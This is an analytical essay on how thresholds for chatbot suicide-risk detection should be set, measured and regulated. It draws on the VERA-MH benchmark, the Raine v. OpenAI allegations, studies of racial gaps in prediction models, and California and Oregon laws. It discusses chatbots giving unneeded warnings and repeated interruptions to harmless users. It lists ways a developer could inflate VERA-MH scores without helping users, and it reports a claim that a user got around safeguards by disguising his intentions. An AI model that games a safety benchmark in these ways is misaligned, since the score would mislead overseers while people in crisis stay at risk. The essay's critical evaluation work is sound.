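Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good guide to an outcome once people use it as a target. People look for the easiest ways to improve the measure, and some of those ways do nothing for the outcome or make it worse.

This can happen with sensitivity even if nobody cheats. An operator can measure sensitivity only among people who disclose something, but it wants to help everyone in crisis:

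share of all crises caught = share who disclose × sensitivity among those who disclose

Suppose that 90% of the 1,500 people in crisis in the running example write something the detector could catch, and that the operator starts at the strict setting. Its managers then set a target of 95% sensitivity, so the team moves to the loose setting. To show that it takes each flag seriously, the team also replaces a helpline message with a notice to a relative or a police visit. Users hear about these interventions, and only 60% of people in crisis still disclose anything.

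| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Disclose something | 1,350 (90%) | 900 (60%) |
| Measured sensitivity | 70% | 96.7% |
| Crises caught | 945 | 870 |
| Misses that an audit could find | 405 | 30 |
| People who disclose nothing | 150 | 600 |
| Total not caught | 555 | 630 |

The system now catches 75 fewer people in crisis each week, even though the team has met its target and a perfect audit of the conversations would show misses falling from 405 to 30. The harsher responses caused the drop by discouraging disclosure. If the loose setting had kept the helpline message and disclosure had stayed at 90%, it would have caught about 1,305 people.

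With these sensitivities, the change does net harm if disclosure falls below about 65%. The drop to 60% is illustrative, because the evidence on concealment does not show how far disclosure would fall among chatbot users.

### VERA-MH as a target

A public benchmark is especially likely to become a target, because companies can use it to compare themselves with competitors. VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Language models play the users, and another model, the judge, grades whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, responded supportively and stayed within the limits of an AI.

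Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the judge model with clinicians. They generated 90 conversations between ten invented users and three chatbots, and three clinicians graded each one. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view. With three other models as the judge, agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

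This is good evidence that the judge can apply the written rules about as consistently as clinicians can. It was less reliable on the worst replies. Of the 106 majority ratings of "high potential for harm" that clinicians gave, the four judge models missed between 16 and 24 (15% to 23%). In more than a quarter of the clinicians' own disagreements, one rated as best practice what another rated as highly harmful. All the researchers and clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, and clinicians elsewhere might agree less often.

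The ratings also show that the chatbots rarely failed to notice a risk. Clinicians gave 270 ratings for detection, and only 4 were "harmful" because the chatbot had overlooked the risk. In 144 of the 270 ratings on the next question, the chatbot had failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. Lowering a detection threshold would do little to improve chatbots like these.

A developer could improve its VERA-MH results in several ways that might not help real users:

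- It could train on the ten invented users, whose descriptions are public along with the rest of the code.
- It could add the same paragraph to every sensitive reply, with a 24-hour helpline and advice to contact both a professional and a trusted person. Leaving these out accounted for many of the harmful ratings, while a repetitive or robotic reply counts only as "suboptimal".
- It could make the chatbot ask about suicide far too often. A missed risk counts as highly harmful, but a false alarm is only suboptimal, and clinicians saw no risk in just 14% of their ratings of the simulated users.
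- It could fix failures in short conversations and ignore long ones, because the validation study stopped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words.

Some of these changes might help. A direct question is often the right response to an ambiguous message, and the benchmark identifies which rule a chatbot broke, so developers can fix real faults. But a company is mistaken if it treats a better grade as proof that users are safer. Bentley and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a comprehensive certification, and acknowledge that they do not know whether its results carry over to real users. Their study contains no evidence that a company has gamed the benchmark.

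Keeping some of VERA-MH's invented users private would make it harder to train chatbots on the test. Adding many more users who are not in crisis, such as novelists and exhausted students, would make false alarms count. Even then, VERA-MH would grade only the chatbot's replies, not whether a reviewer opened a flagged case or a parent received a notice.

### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

A detector's high scores can also fail to trigger any intervention. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, no safeguard ended the conversations, notified his parents or required a handover to human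 help.

If these counts are right, the threshold was not the main problem. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the system was already flagging fairly weak signals. Even a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 flags. Lowering the actual threshold further would have added more flags that got no response.

The safeguards OpenAI described in August 2025 fit this account. The company said a small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, but it described no such review for users who might harm themselves. For those users, it relied on the chatbot's replies, helpline referrals and automatic blocking of unsafe content.

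The complaint also describes a failure that no practical threshold could have prevented. The last image Adam uploaded showed his preparations but allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. Only a threshold of zero would have caught it, and that would flag every image from every user. A system that considered the preceding months of messages might have scored it much higher.

The family says OpenAI's systems produced the scores as Adam wrote, but how the family obtained them is unclear. Plaintiffs file a complaint before the company has to hand over its internal records, so the family's lawyers may have run his messages through OpenAI's moderation tool afterwards. If so, the counts show what the tool could have flagged, and OpenAI may not have had those results on file.

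The counts also come from one account, which the lawyers examined because its owner had died. To judge a rule such as "review anyone with 20 flagged messages in a week", an outsider would need to know how many other accounts met it and how many of those belonged to people in crisis. OpenAI could work out the first number from its own data. The family also cites the company's claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but at a prevalence of 0.15%, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.85% accurate.

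In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards.

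Those points concern who or what caused his death, which is for a court to decide. They do not explain why hundreds of flags would have led to no human review, and OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the counts. The referrals also show the weakness of using helpline messages as a measure of success, since that measure would count more than 100 successes in Adam's conversations.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published its statement about classifiers that underestimated severity. It said that it was "tuning those thresholds so protections trigger when they should", but it was referring to thresholds for blocking unsafe content, not for alerting reviewers or parents. OpenAI did not say which measure it was using to decide when protections "should" trigger, or how many more false alarms it would accept. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI improved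 the thresholds or only lowered them.

### Pressures in both directions

A publicised death pushes thresholds down. Lawyers and journalists can point to one person, their messages and the lack of a response more easily than to the thousands of people who would have received an unnecessary escalation at a lower threshold. More lawsuits have followed the Raines'. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is another wrongful-death suit and also alleges defective product design.

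Other pressures push thresholds up. The loose setting in the running example needs 42 more reviewers than the strict one and would bring in more complaints. Warnings may also interrupt conversations that a company wants to continue. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to maximise session length, and that Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. OpenAI says that its goal is not to hold people's attention and that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. Outsiders could check that claim only if they saw which measures the company used to compare thresholds.

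There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out at the right threshold, and they probably affect each type of response differently. A banner costs almost nothing to show and leaves a record that the company offered help, so fear of lawsuits may lead to too many banners. Human review and notices to relatives require staff, and mistakes are more likely to anger somebody, so companies may use them too rarely. The result could be a service that shows a helpline number to novelists who don't need it but has no staff to read the messages of a teenager who has seen the number many times. This is a guess about incentives, and testing it would require error rates for each type of response, which companies rarely publish.

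### What to report instead

An operator should report both kinds of error for each response, using the prevalence among its actual users. Suppose that the operator in the running example shows banners at the loose setting and sends cases to reviewers at the strict one. For a week in which all 1,500 people in crisis disclosed something, its report could start like this:

| | Helpline banner | Human review |
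|---|---|---|
| Setting | Loose | Strict |
| Crises caught | 1,450 of 1,500 | 1,050 of 1,500 |
| Missed crises | 50 | 450 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 21,967 | 1,997 |
| Unnecessary escalations per crisis caught | 15 | 1.9 |

A reader can see that the strict setting misses 450 people and ask whether the operator should hire more reviewers. A reader given only a single figure, such as 99.76% accuracy, would not see those misses. The report should also give the break-even probability the operator chose for each response, so that others can calculate the net benefit and dispute the values behind that choice.

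Real counts would be estimates, so the operator should publish their margins of error, along with its definition of a crisis, its deadline for each response and the number of unflagged conversations that clinicians read to look for missed crises.

These figures could become targets too. A team could reduce its reported misses by narrowing the definition of a crisis, or by giving borderline conversations to clinicians who rarely see a crisis in them. This would be harder if someone outside the team chose the random sample and the clinicians. If the definition changes, the operator should recalculate earlier results under the new one, so that a change of wording does not look like an improvement.

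Finally, the operator needs to estimate how many people disclose nothing. It could run an anonymous survey, kept separate from users' accounts, asking whether they have had suicidal thoughts they chose not to mention to the chatbot, and why. Some people will not answer honestly, so the estimate may be unreliable, but a sharp rise after police visits are introduced would be a warning. In the invented example, the share of people in crisis who disclosed nothing rose from 10% to 40%, while measured sensitivity looked good.

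## Who bears each error and who gets to set the threshold

The company or institution running a detector usually chooses its threshold, although other people bear most of the harm from both errors.

### Who pays for each error

| | Missed crisis | Unnecessary escalation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Injury or death, or a night alone without help | Annoyance, exposure of private writing, a police visit or a hospital stay |
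| Family | Bereavement, or caring for someone after an attempt | Fear and conflict at home after a mistaken notice |
| Operator | Lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity | Review time, complaints and some lost users |
| Reviewers | Distress on learning that they dismissed a real case | More files to read, most of them harmless |
| Police | An emergency that earlier help might have prevented | A wasted visit, with some risk to everyone present |
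| Crisis lines | Calls that come later, when the danger is greater | Contacts from people who did not need the line |

The operator stands to lose more from a missed crisis than from an unnecessary intervention. After a death, a family can sue, as the Raines did, but a court would not normally compensate a novelist for seeing an unwanted banner. Even after a mistaken police visit, the person and their household suffer the harm, the city pays the officers, and the company may pay for little more than the call.

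The break-even formula shows how far this could distort a threshold. Suppose catching a crisis saves the operator an average of $1,000 in legal costs, and an unnecessary police visit costs it $10. Its break-even probability is 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%, so it would prefer the loose setting in the running example. But if the break-even probability for everyone affected is 20%, the loose setting is worse than having no detector. The operator's interests would match everyone else's only if each unnecessary visit cost it $250. A city could charge companies for such visits, as many American cities do for repeated false burglar alarms.

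Losing users might lead the operator to raise the threshold again. If 5% of people with a false alarm left, about 1,100 of the million users would leave each week at the loose setting, compared with 100 at the strict setting. If the detector flagged different people every week, the loss at the loose setting would be about 57,000 users a year, or almost 6%. The true figure is probably much lower, because false alarms tend to fall on the same people, and only one of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed clearly described switching chatbots.

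Privacy law can also make false alarms a legal risk for the operator. Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, published by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that Washington State and Connecticut protect software's conclusions about a user's mental state as health data. A company that wrongly labels a novelist suicidal therefore holds false and sensitive health data about them. One unnecessary escalation usually does the operator little harm, but a large number could drive users away or bring in a regulator.

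### Why one threshold can miss more people in some groups

Misses can also harm some groups of users more than others. In *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide* (2021), Coley, Johnson and colleagues used records of almost 14 million outpatient mental-health visits to build two models that predict suicide within 90 days, then tested both separately by race and ethnicity. The table shows one model's results, as reported in Healio's *'You have to look' to see if suicide prediction models harm certain racial/ethnic groups* (2021) and Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

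| Patients | Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | Area under the curve (AUC) | Sensitivity when flagging the top 10% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 0.83 | 62.2% |
| Black | 0.56 | 0.78 | 10% |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 5.71 | 0.64 | 27.5% |

The model's AUC was not far lower for Black patients than for White patients, so it ranked Black patients against one another fairly well. But few of their scores reached the common threshold. This is probably because the model could use race and ethnicity as predictors and learned to give Black patients lower scores, since recorded suicides followed their visits only about a fifth as often as White patients' visits. Lowering the threshold for Black patients would catch more of those at risk.

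According to Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), flagging the top 5% of visits identified nearly half of the suicides among White patients and about 7% among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Changing the threshold would do much less for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. They need a better model, because the model's AUC for them was 0.60, not much better than chance.

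These gaps are estimated from small numbers. Judging by the published rates, only about 32 visits by Black patients and 10 by American Indian and Alaska Native patients in the test data came before a suicide. The 95% interval for sensitivity among Black patients runs from 0% to 23%, and even the upper end is far below the sensitivity for White patients.

A detector's sensitivity can differ between groups even when its scores are accurate in both. Suppose that everyone's risk of a crisis is either 5% or 0.5%, and that a detector assigns each person the correct risk and flags everyone at 5%. In a group of 100,000 where 20,000 people have the higher risk, it catches 1,000 of 1,400 crises, or 71%. In another group of 100,000 where only 4,000 people have the higher risk, it catches 200 of 680, or 29%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and 5% of the flags are correct in each. To equalise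 the miss rates, the operator would have to flag some people with a 0.5% risk in one group but not people with the same risk in the other.

The stronger complaint is that people with equal risk may get unequal scores. Kaiser Permanente suggests several possible reasons. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have more trouble getting mental-health care, so their records contain less information, and clinicians are less likely to diagnose them. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents. Those errors would be especially hard to correct, because developers would train and test the model on the same faulty death records.

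Other studies disagree about how common such gaps are. Kaiser Permanente audited the suicide-attempt model it had deployed in Washington State and found no racial or ethnic disparities in its performance. Papini and colleagues tested a model of suicide attempts on 1.4 million visits in northern California. Healio (2023) reports that the model's AUC was about 0.85 and varied little between groups, but at 95% specificity, sensitivity was as low as 28% in one group. Groups with similar AUCs can therefore have different miss rates at the threshold a hospital uses.

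*Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients* reports similar error rates for Black and White patients who had post-traumatic stress disorder and received opioids. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports a sensitivity of zero for Black patients in some tests, but one of its patient groups included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so sensitivity in that group could only be 0% or 100%. Studies often have no results for American Indian patients. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that one existing model's validation sample of 77,973 people had no reported American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

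Evidence about detectors that read messages is weaker still. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score possible replies while developers train a chatbot. These models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language than for those in White Mainstream English. The reward models were not detecting crises, but a crisis classifier trained mostly on mainstream English could have the same weakness. An operator could test for it as the paper did, by comparing scores for paired texts that say the same thing in each dialect.

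Without such a test, the average could hide a large gap between groups. In the running example, the strict setting catches 1,050 of 1,500 people in crisis, or 70%. If 150 of the 1,500 write in a dialect that the detector handles poorly, it might catch only 60 of them (40%) and 990 of the other 1,350 (73%), and the average would still be 70%.

The harm of a false alarm can also differ between groups. The Washington Post's database shows that police shoot and kill Black Americans at more than twice the rate of White Americans, relative to population. That figure is not specific to welfare checks. If a mistaken visit did twice as much harm in one group, a break-even probability of 20% would rise to 33% for that group. But with a higher threshold, fewer people in that group would be sent help in a real crisis. Sending a mental-health team instead of police would reduce the harm without that tradeoff.

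Software that helps dispatchers may add another inequality. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on simulated police calls in English and Mandarin. The models treated people differently by religious appearance, gender and race when the incident's severity was ambiguous, but the bias largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, and racial bias was stronger in English. If real dispatch software behaves the same way, an alert based on a borderline score would be more vulnerable to bias than one about an attempt already under way.

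### Samaritans Radar and consent

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis line, launched a free Twitter tool called Samaritans Radar. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed posted a phrase that might indicate distress. The people whose tweets the tool scanned had not agreed to this, and nobody told them about it.

Samaritans suspended the tool after nine days and closed it permanently the following March. Twitter users, including people from the mental-health community, had objected to the secret monitoring. They also warned that people would censor their own tweets and that bullies could use the alerts. The charity had argued on its website that the tweets were public, so privacy was not an issue.

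The UK's data protection regulator disagreed, in a letter published in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It concluded that the charity was responsible for the data, had not sought consent from the people it flagged, and was unlikely to have complied with the law. It said that an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the tweet it links to. It also noted that most of the tool's testers were connected to the project, and many wanted it to succeed. Testing the tool with people who would be monitored might have revealed the objections before launch.

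In the letter, the regulator treats false alarms as a legal problem in themselves. Media reports had suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine, and the regulator questioned whether such a system could be fair to the people it monitored. The loose setting in the running example is only slightly better, with 6.2% of flags correct. Nobody appears to have verified the 4% figure, and the regulator imposed no penalty in the letter, so the case doesn't establish a minimum predictive value. The case does show that a well-meaning charity can lose a whole programme because the people it scores never agreed to be scored.

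OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids this problem by letting the user choose the recipient, but it can only help people who have enrolled. A health system may also lose information about people who don't trust it. In the data that Coley, Johnson and colleagues used, patients with no recorded race or ethnicity had the highest suicide rate, and the model missed most of those deaths. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrust health systems or have too little contact with them for anyone to have recorded their race or ethnicity. If distrust is the reason, scoring them without permission could make them even harder to help.

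### Calling the authorities about a child

As with crisis lines, the case for acting without consent is strongest when someone is in immediate danger, but for children it can extend to less immediate risks. Parents already make many decisions about a child's care, so telling them about a risk overrides the child's wishes without giving the decision to a stranger. A 13-year-old may also be less able than an adult to judge whether they need help.

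In September 2025, Sam Altman said it would be reasonable for OpenAI to call the authorities about a suicidal young person if it could not reach the parents. Fox News reports that he acknowledged this would reduce privacy but considered preventing a tragedy more important. Fox News presented the remark as a new policy, although Altman was describing what would be reasonable.

To support his case, Altman estimated that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that, if 10% of the world uses ChatGPT, about 1,500 of them may have used it. This assumes that people who die by suicide are as likely as everyone else to use ChatGPT. Most people who die by suicide are adults. OpenAI's prevalence estimate implies that about 1.35 million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 900 for every death in Altman's estimate. Many of the other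 899 still need help, but the comparison shows how many police visits a broad rule could cause.

Calling the police when a parent doesn't answer the phone is also a problem, because the company would be moving to a more harmful response even though the child is no more likely to be in danger. If the break-even probability is 9% for a notice to parents and 20% for a police visit, a teenager with a 12% probability of being in crisis qualifies only for the notice. When nobody answers, the company should try another adult or offer a direct connection to a helpline. It should call the authorities only if the case would have justified that anyway.

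Alerting a parent can also endanger a child if the parent is violent or hostile, and it can discourage children from disclosing. These risks count most against alerting a parent when the signals are weak, and much less when a child says a suicide attempt is under way.

### What three state laws require

California and Oregon now require some escalations, but none of the three laws below sets a score or probability at which an operator must act.

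| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | California's Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | October 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Covers | All users | All users | Children |
| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | The user expresses ideation or intent about suicide or self-harm | The operator determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" |
| Response | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to 988, then further intervention if the user continues | Notice to a linked parent, or a direct connection to a helpline |
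| Count of referrals or notices | Annual report to the state, which publishes the data | Annual public report | None |
| Must report false alarms | No | No | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines them more narrowly, as systems that simulate a sustained relationship. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*. In both states, the operator has to decide whether a line like "I just want it to be over" expresses suicidal ideation.

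Someone injured by a violation of either law can recover at least $1,000 per violation. Failing to give a required referral can be a violation, but giving an unnecessary one is not a violation under either law. The law firm Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* concludes that companies now have to "prevent or pay". It also says that any user can sue, which is too broad because a plaintiff must show that the violation caused a loss or injury. Even so, companies have a reason to lower their thresholds, which is probably harmless when the only intervention is a banner.

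From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report their protocols and how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The report may include only the information listed in the law, so an operator that wanted to publish its false alarms would have to do so elsewhere. Like any count of escalations, the referral count does not show how many people in crisis the service reached.

Oregon also requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide what to do when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This could lead operators to have their chatbots ask what is stopping the person from seeking help, which chatbots rarely did in the audit by Nepal and colleagues. But it could also mean that a novelist wrongly flagged as suicidal is interrupted again and again, more insistently each time.

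Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Most of its requirements start on 1 July 2027. The law keeps SB 243's referral rule and adds duties for services that children can use.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if this does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the notice. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly with a crisis helpline. An operator could therefore comply without alerting any parents, although Common Sense Media's report treated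 missing parental alerts as a failure under this law.

An earlier version would have required operators to notify the parents of children with linked accounts within 12 hours of signs of "substantial risk", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The final wording raises the threshold to a more serious threat and replaces the 12-hour limit with "as soon as practicable". The duty begins only when the operator determines that such a threat exists, so a company with a high threshold and few reviewers would trigger it less often. A court may have to decide whether a company can avoid the duty by not looking for these threats.

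Adam's Law lets families sue for actual harm from violations of its main safety requirements. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company can also be liable for a false alarm in at least one situation, when it notifies a parent despite a risk of serious harm to the child and the child is then hurt. A cautious company could avoid that liability by offering only the helpline connection, so the law may lead to fewer parental notices than its supporters expect.

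Once an operator has sent a notice, it must also keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm, and it cannot delete the child's account during that time. Since the operator may not know which notices were mistakes, it would probably keep the conversations of wrongly flagged children too.

The law does provide some ways to examine false alarms. Operators must assess the risk of "covered harms", which include severe emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Independent auditors must describe how the operator tested its safeguards. These audits must start by January 2029 for existing services, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. An auditor could ask how often mistaken notices occur and whether they affect some groups more than others. But the law does not require the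 rate of mistaken notices, and the public gets only a high-level summary.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" detection

SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and Oregon's law requires evidence-based methods for detecting it, but neither law defines the phrase. Hanson objects that no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method exists for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Language models are also inconsistent at recognising passive ideation. In one of her examples, a model treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

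She also argues that detection conflicts with privacy. An operator has to analyse intimate conversations and may need real clinical data to improve its model. Removing identifying details from those data can also remove context needed to understand the words, but keeping the details makes the writers easier to identify. If people can withdraw consent to the use of their data, as some privacy laws require, the group most relevant to training may disappear from the dataset.

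The best reply is that these laws require a company to recognise what a user expresses, not to predict who will attempt suicide. The minimum response is a helpline referral, which is worthwhile even when most flags are wrong. A company could reasonably call its method evidence-based if it had measured missed crises and false alarms on its own traffic and published the results. The audit of Ash shows that much of this is possible. Eisenberg and Pienaar, in *Suicidal ideation & self harm detection in conversational AI*, a guide from the crisis-support company ThroughLine, also promise clinical frameworks for detection and a four-level scale that matches signs of risk to responses, but ThroughLine has a commercial interest in persuading operators that such methods exist.

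This reply answers the objection about prediction better than the one about privacy. A company can score a message without keeping it, but an audit for missed crises requires clinicians to read unflagged conversations. Asking users' permission first, as the Ash researchers did, protects privacy but leaves out everyone who refuses. Hanson suggests human review for cases that models fail to detect, which would also require reading unflagged conversations. Regulators could help by defining "evidence-based" in terms of measured error rates and stating what data an operator may use to measure them.

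### Who could set the threshold

Nobody involved has both the necessary data and a stake in every error, so it makes sense to divide the decision.

| Who sets it | Main advantage | Main problem | What they should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Has the scores, traffic and staffing figures | Pays for only some of the harm | Both errors for each response and group, and how it weighed them |
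| Clinicians | Know what a crisis looks like and what treatment can do | See patients at much higher risk than ordinary users | Their definition of a crisis, how often they disagree, and who pays them |
| Regulator | Can weigh harm to people who are not customers | Has little data and may react to the latest tragedy | The exchange rate it chose, its evidence and a date for review |
| User | Knows whom to trust and which response would be harmful | May choose badly during a crisis, or never open the settings | Nothing, but the company must explain who will see what, and how often alerts are wrong |

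A company has to choose the actual score, since a score of 60 may mean something quite different on another detector. Outsiders can still challenge the values behind that choice. *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* shows how much those values matter for suicide models. In groups where suicide was rare, giving sensitivity ten times the weight of precision generally moved the best threshold for the more precise models from the top 0.1% of scores to the top 1%, so the same model would flag ten times as many people.

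Clinicians are the natural choice to define a crisis and estimate how much a response helps. Deciding how many frightening police visits are acceptable involves values as well as medicine, so people who have been suicidal and people who have had an unwanted intervention should also have a say.

A regulator could set limits for the most forceful responses. For example, it might require that at least one in five police referrals concern a real crisis and check a random sample, while leaving the choice of software to the company. Industry groups would probably resist detailed rules, as they did with Adam's Law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators removed duties it considered too prescriptive, and another group said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. A rule about results would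 leave companies more freedom than a rule about methods, but small companies would still have to pay for the audits.

Users can reasonably choose many of the milder settings themselves. In the earlier example of novelists and people who joke about dying, 5% of harmless users received about 91% of that group's false flags. If those users could ask for fewer banners while writing fiction, the operator could avoid many false alarms without changing the threshold for anyone else. Another user might want a lower threshold for telling a sister than for telling an employer or the police. These choices need limits because someone planning suicide could turn every alert off. An operator could keep helpline information available at every setting and delay any request to switch off a trusted contact by a day or two, so that a decision made during a crisis does not take effect at once.
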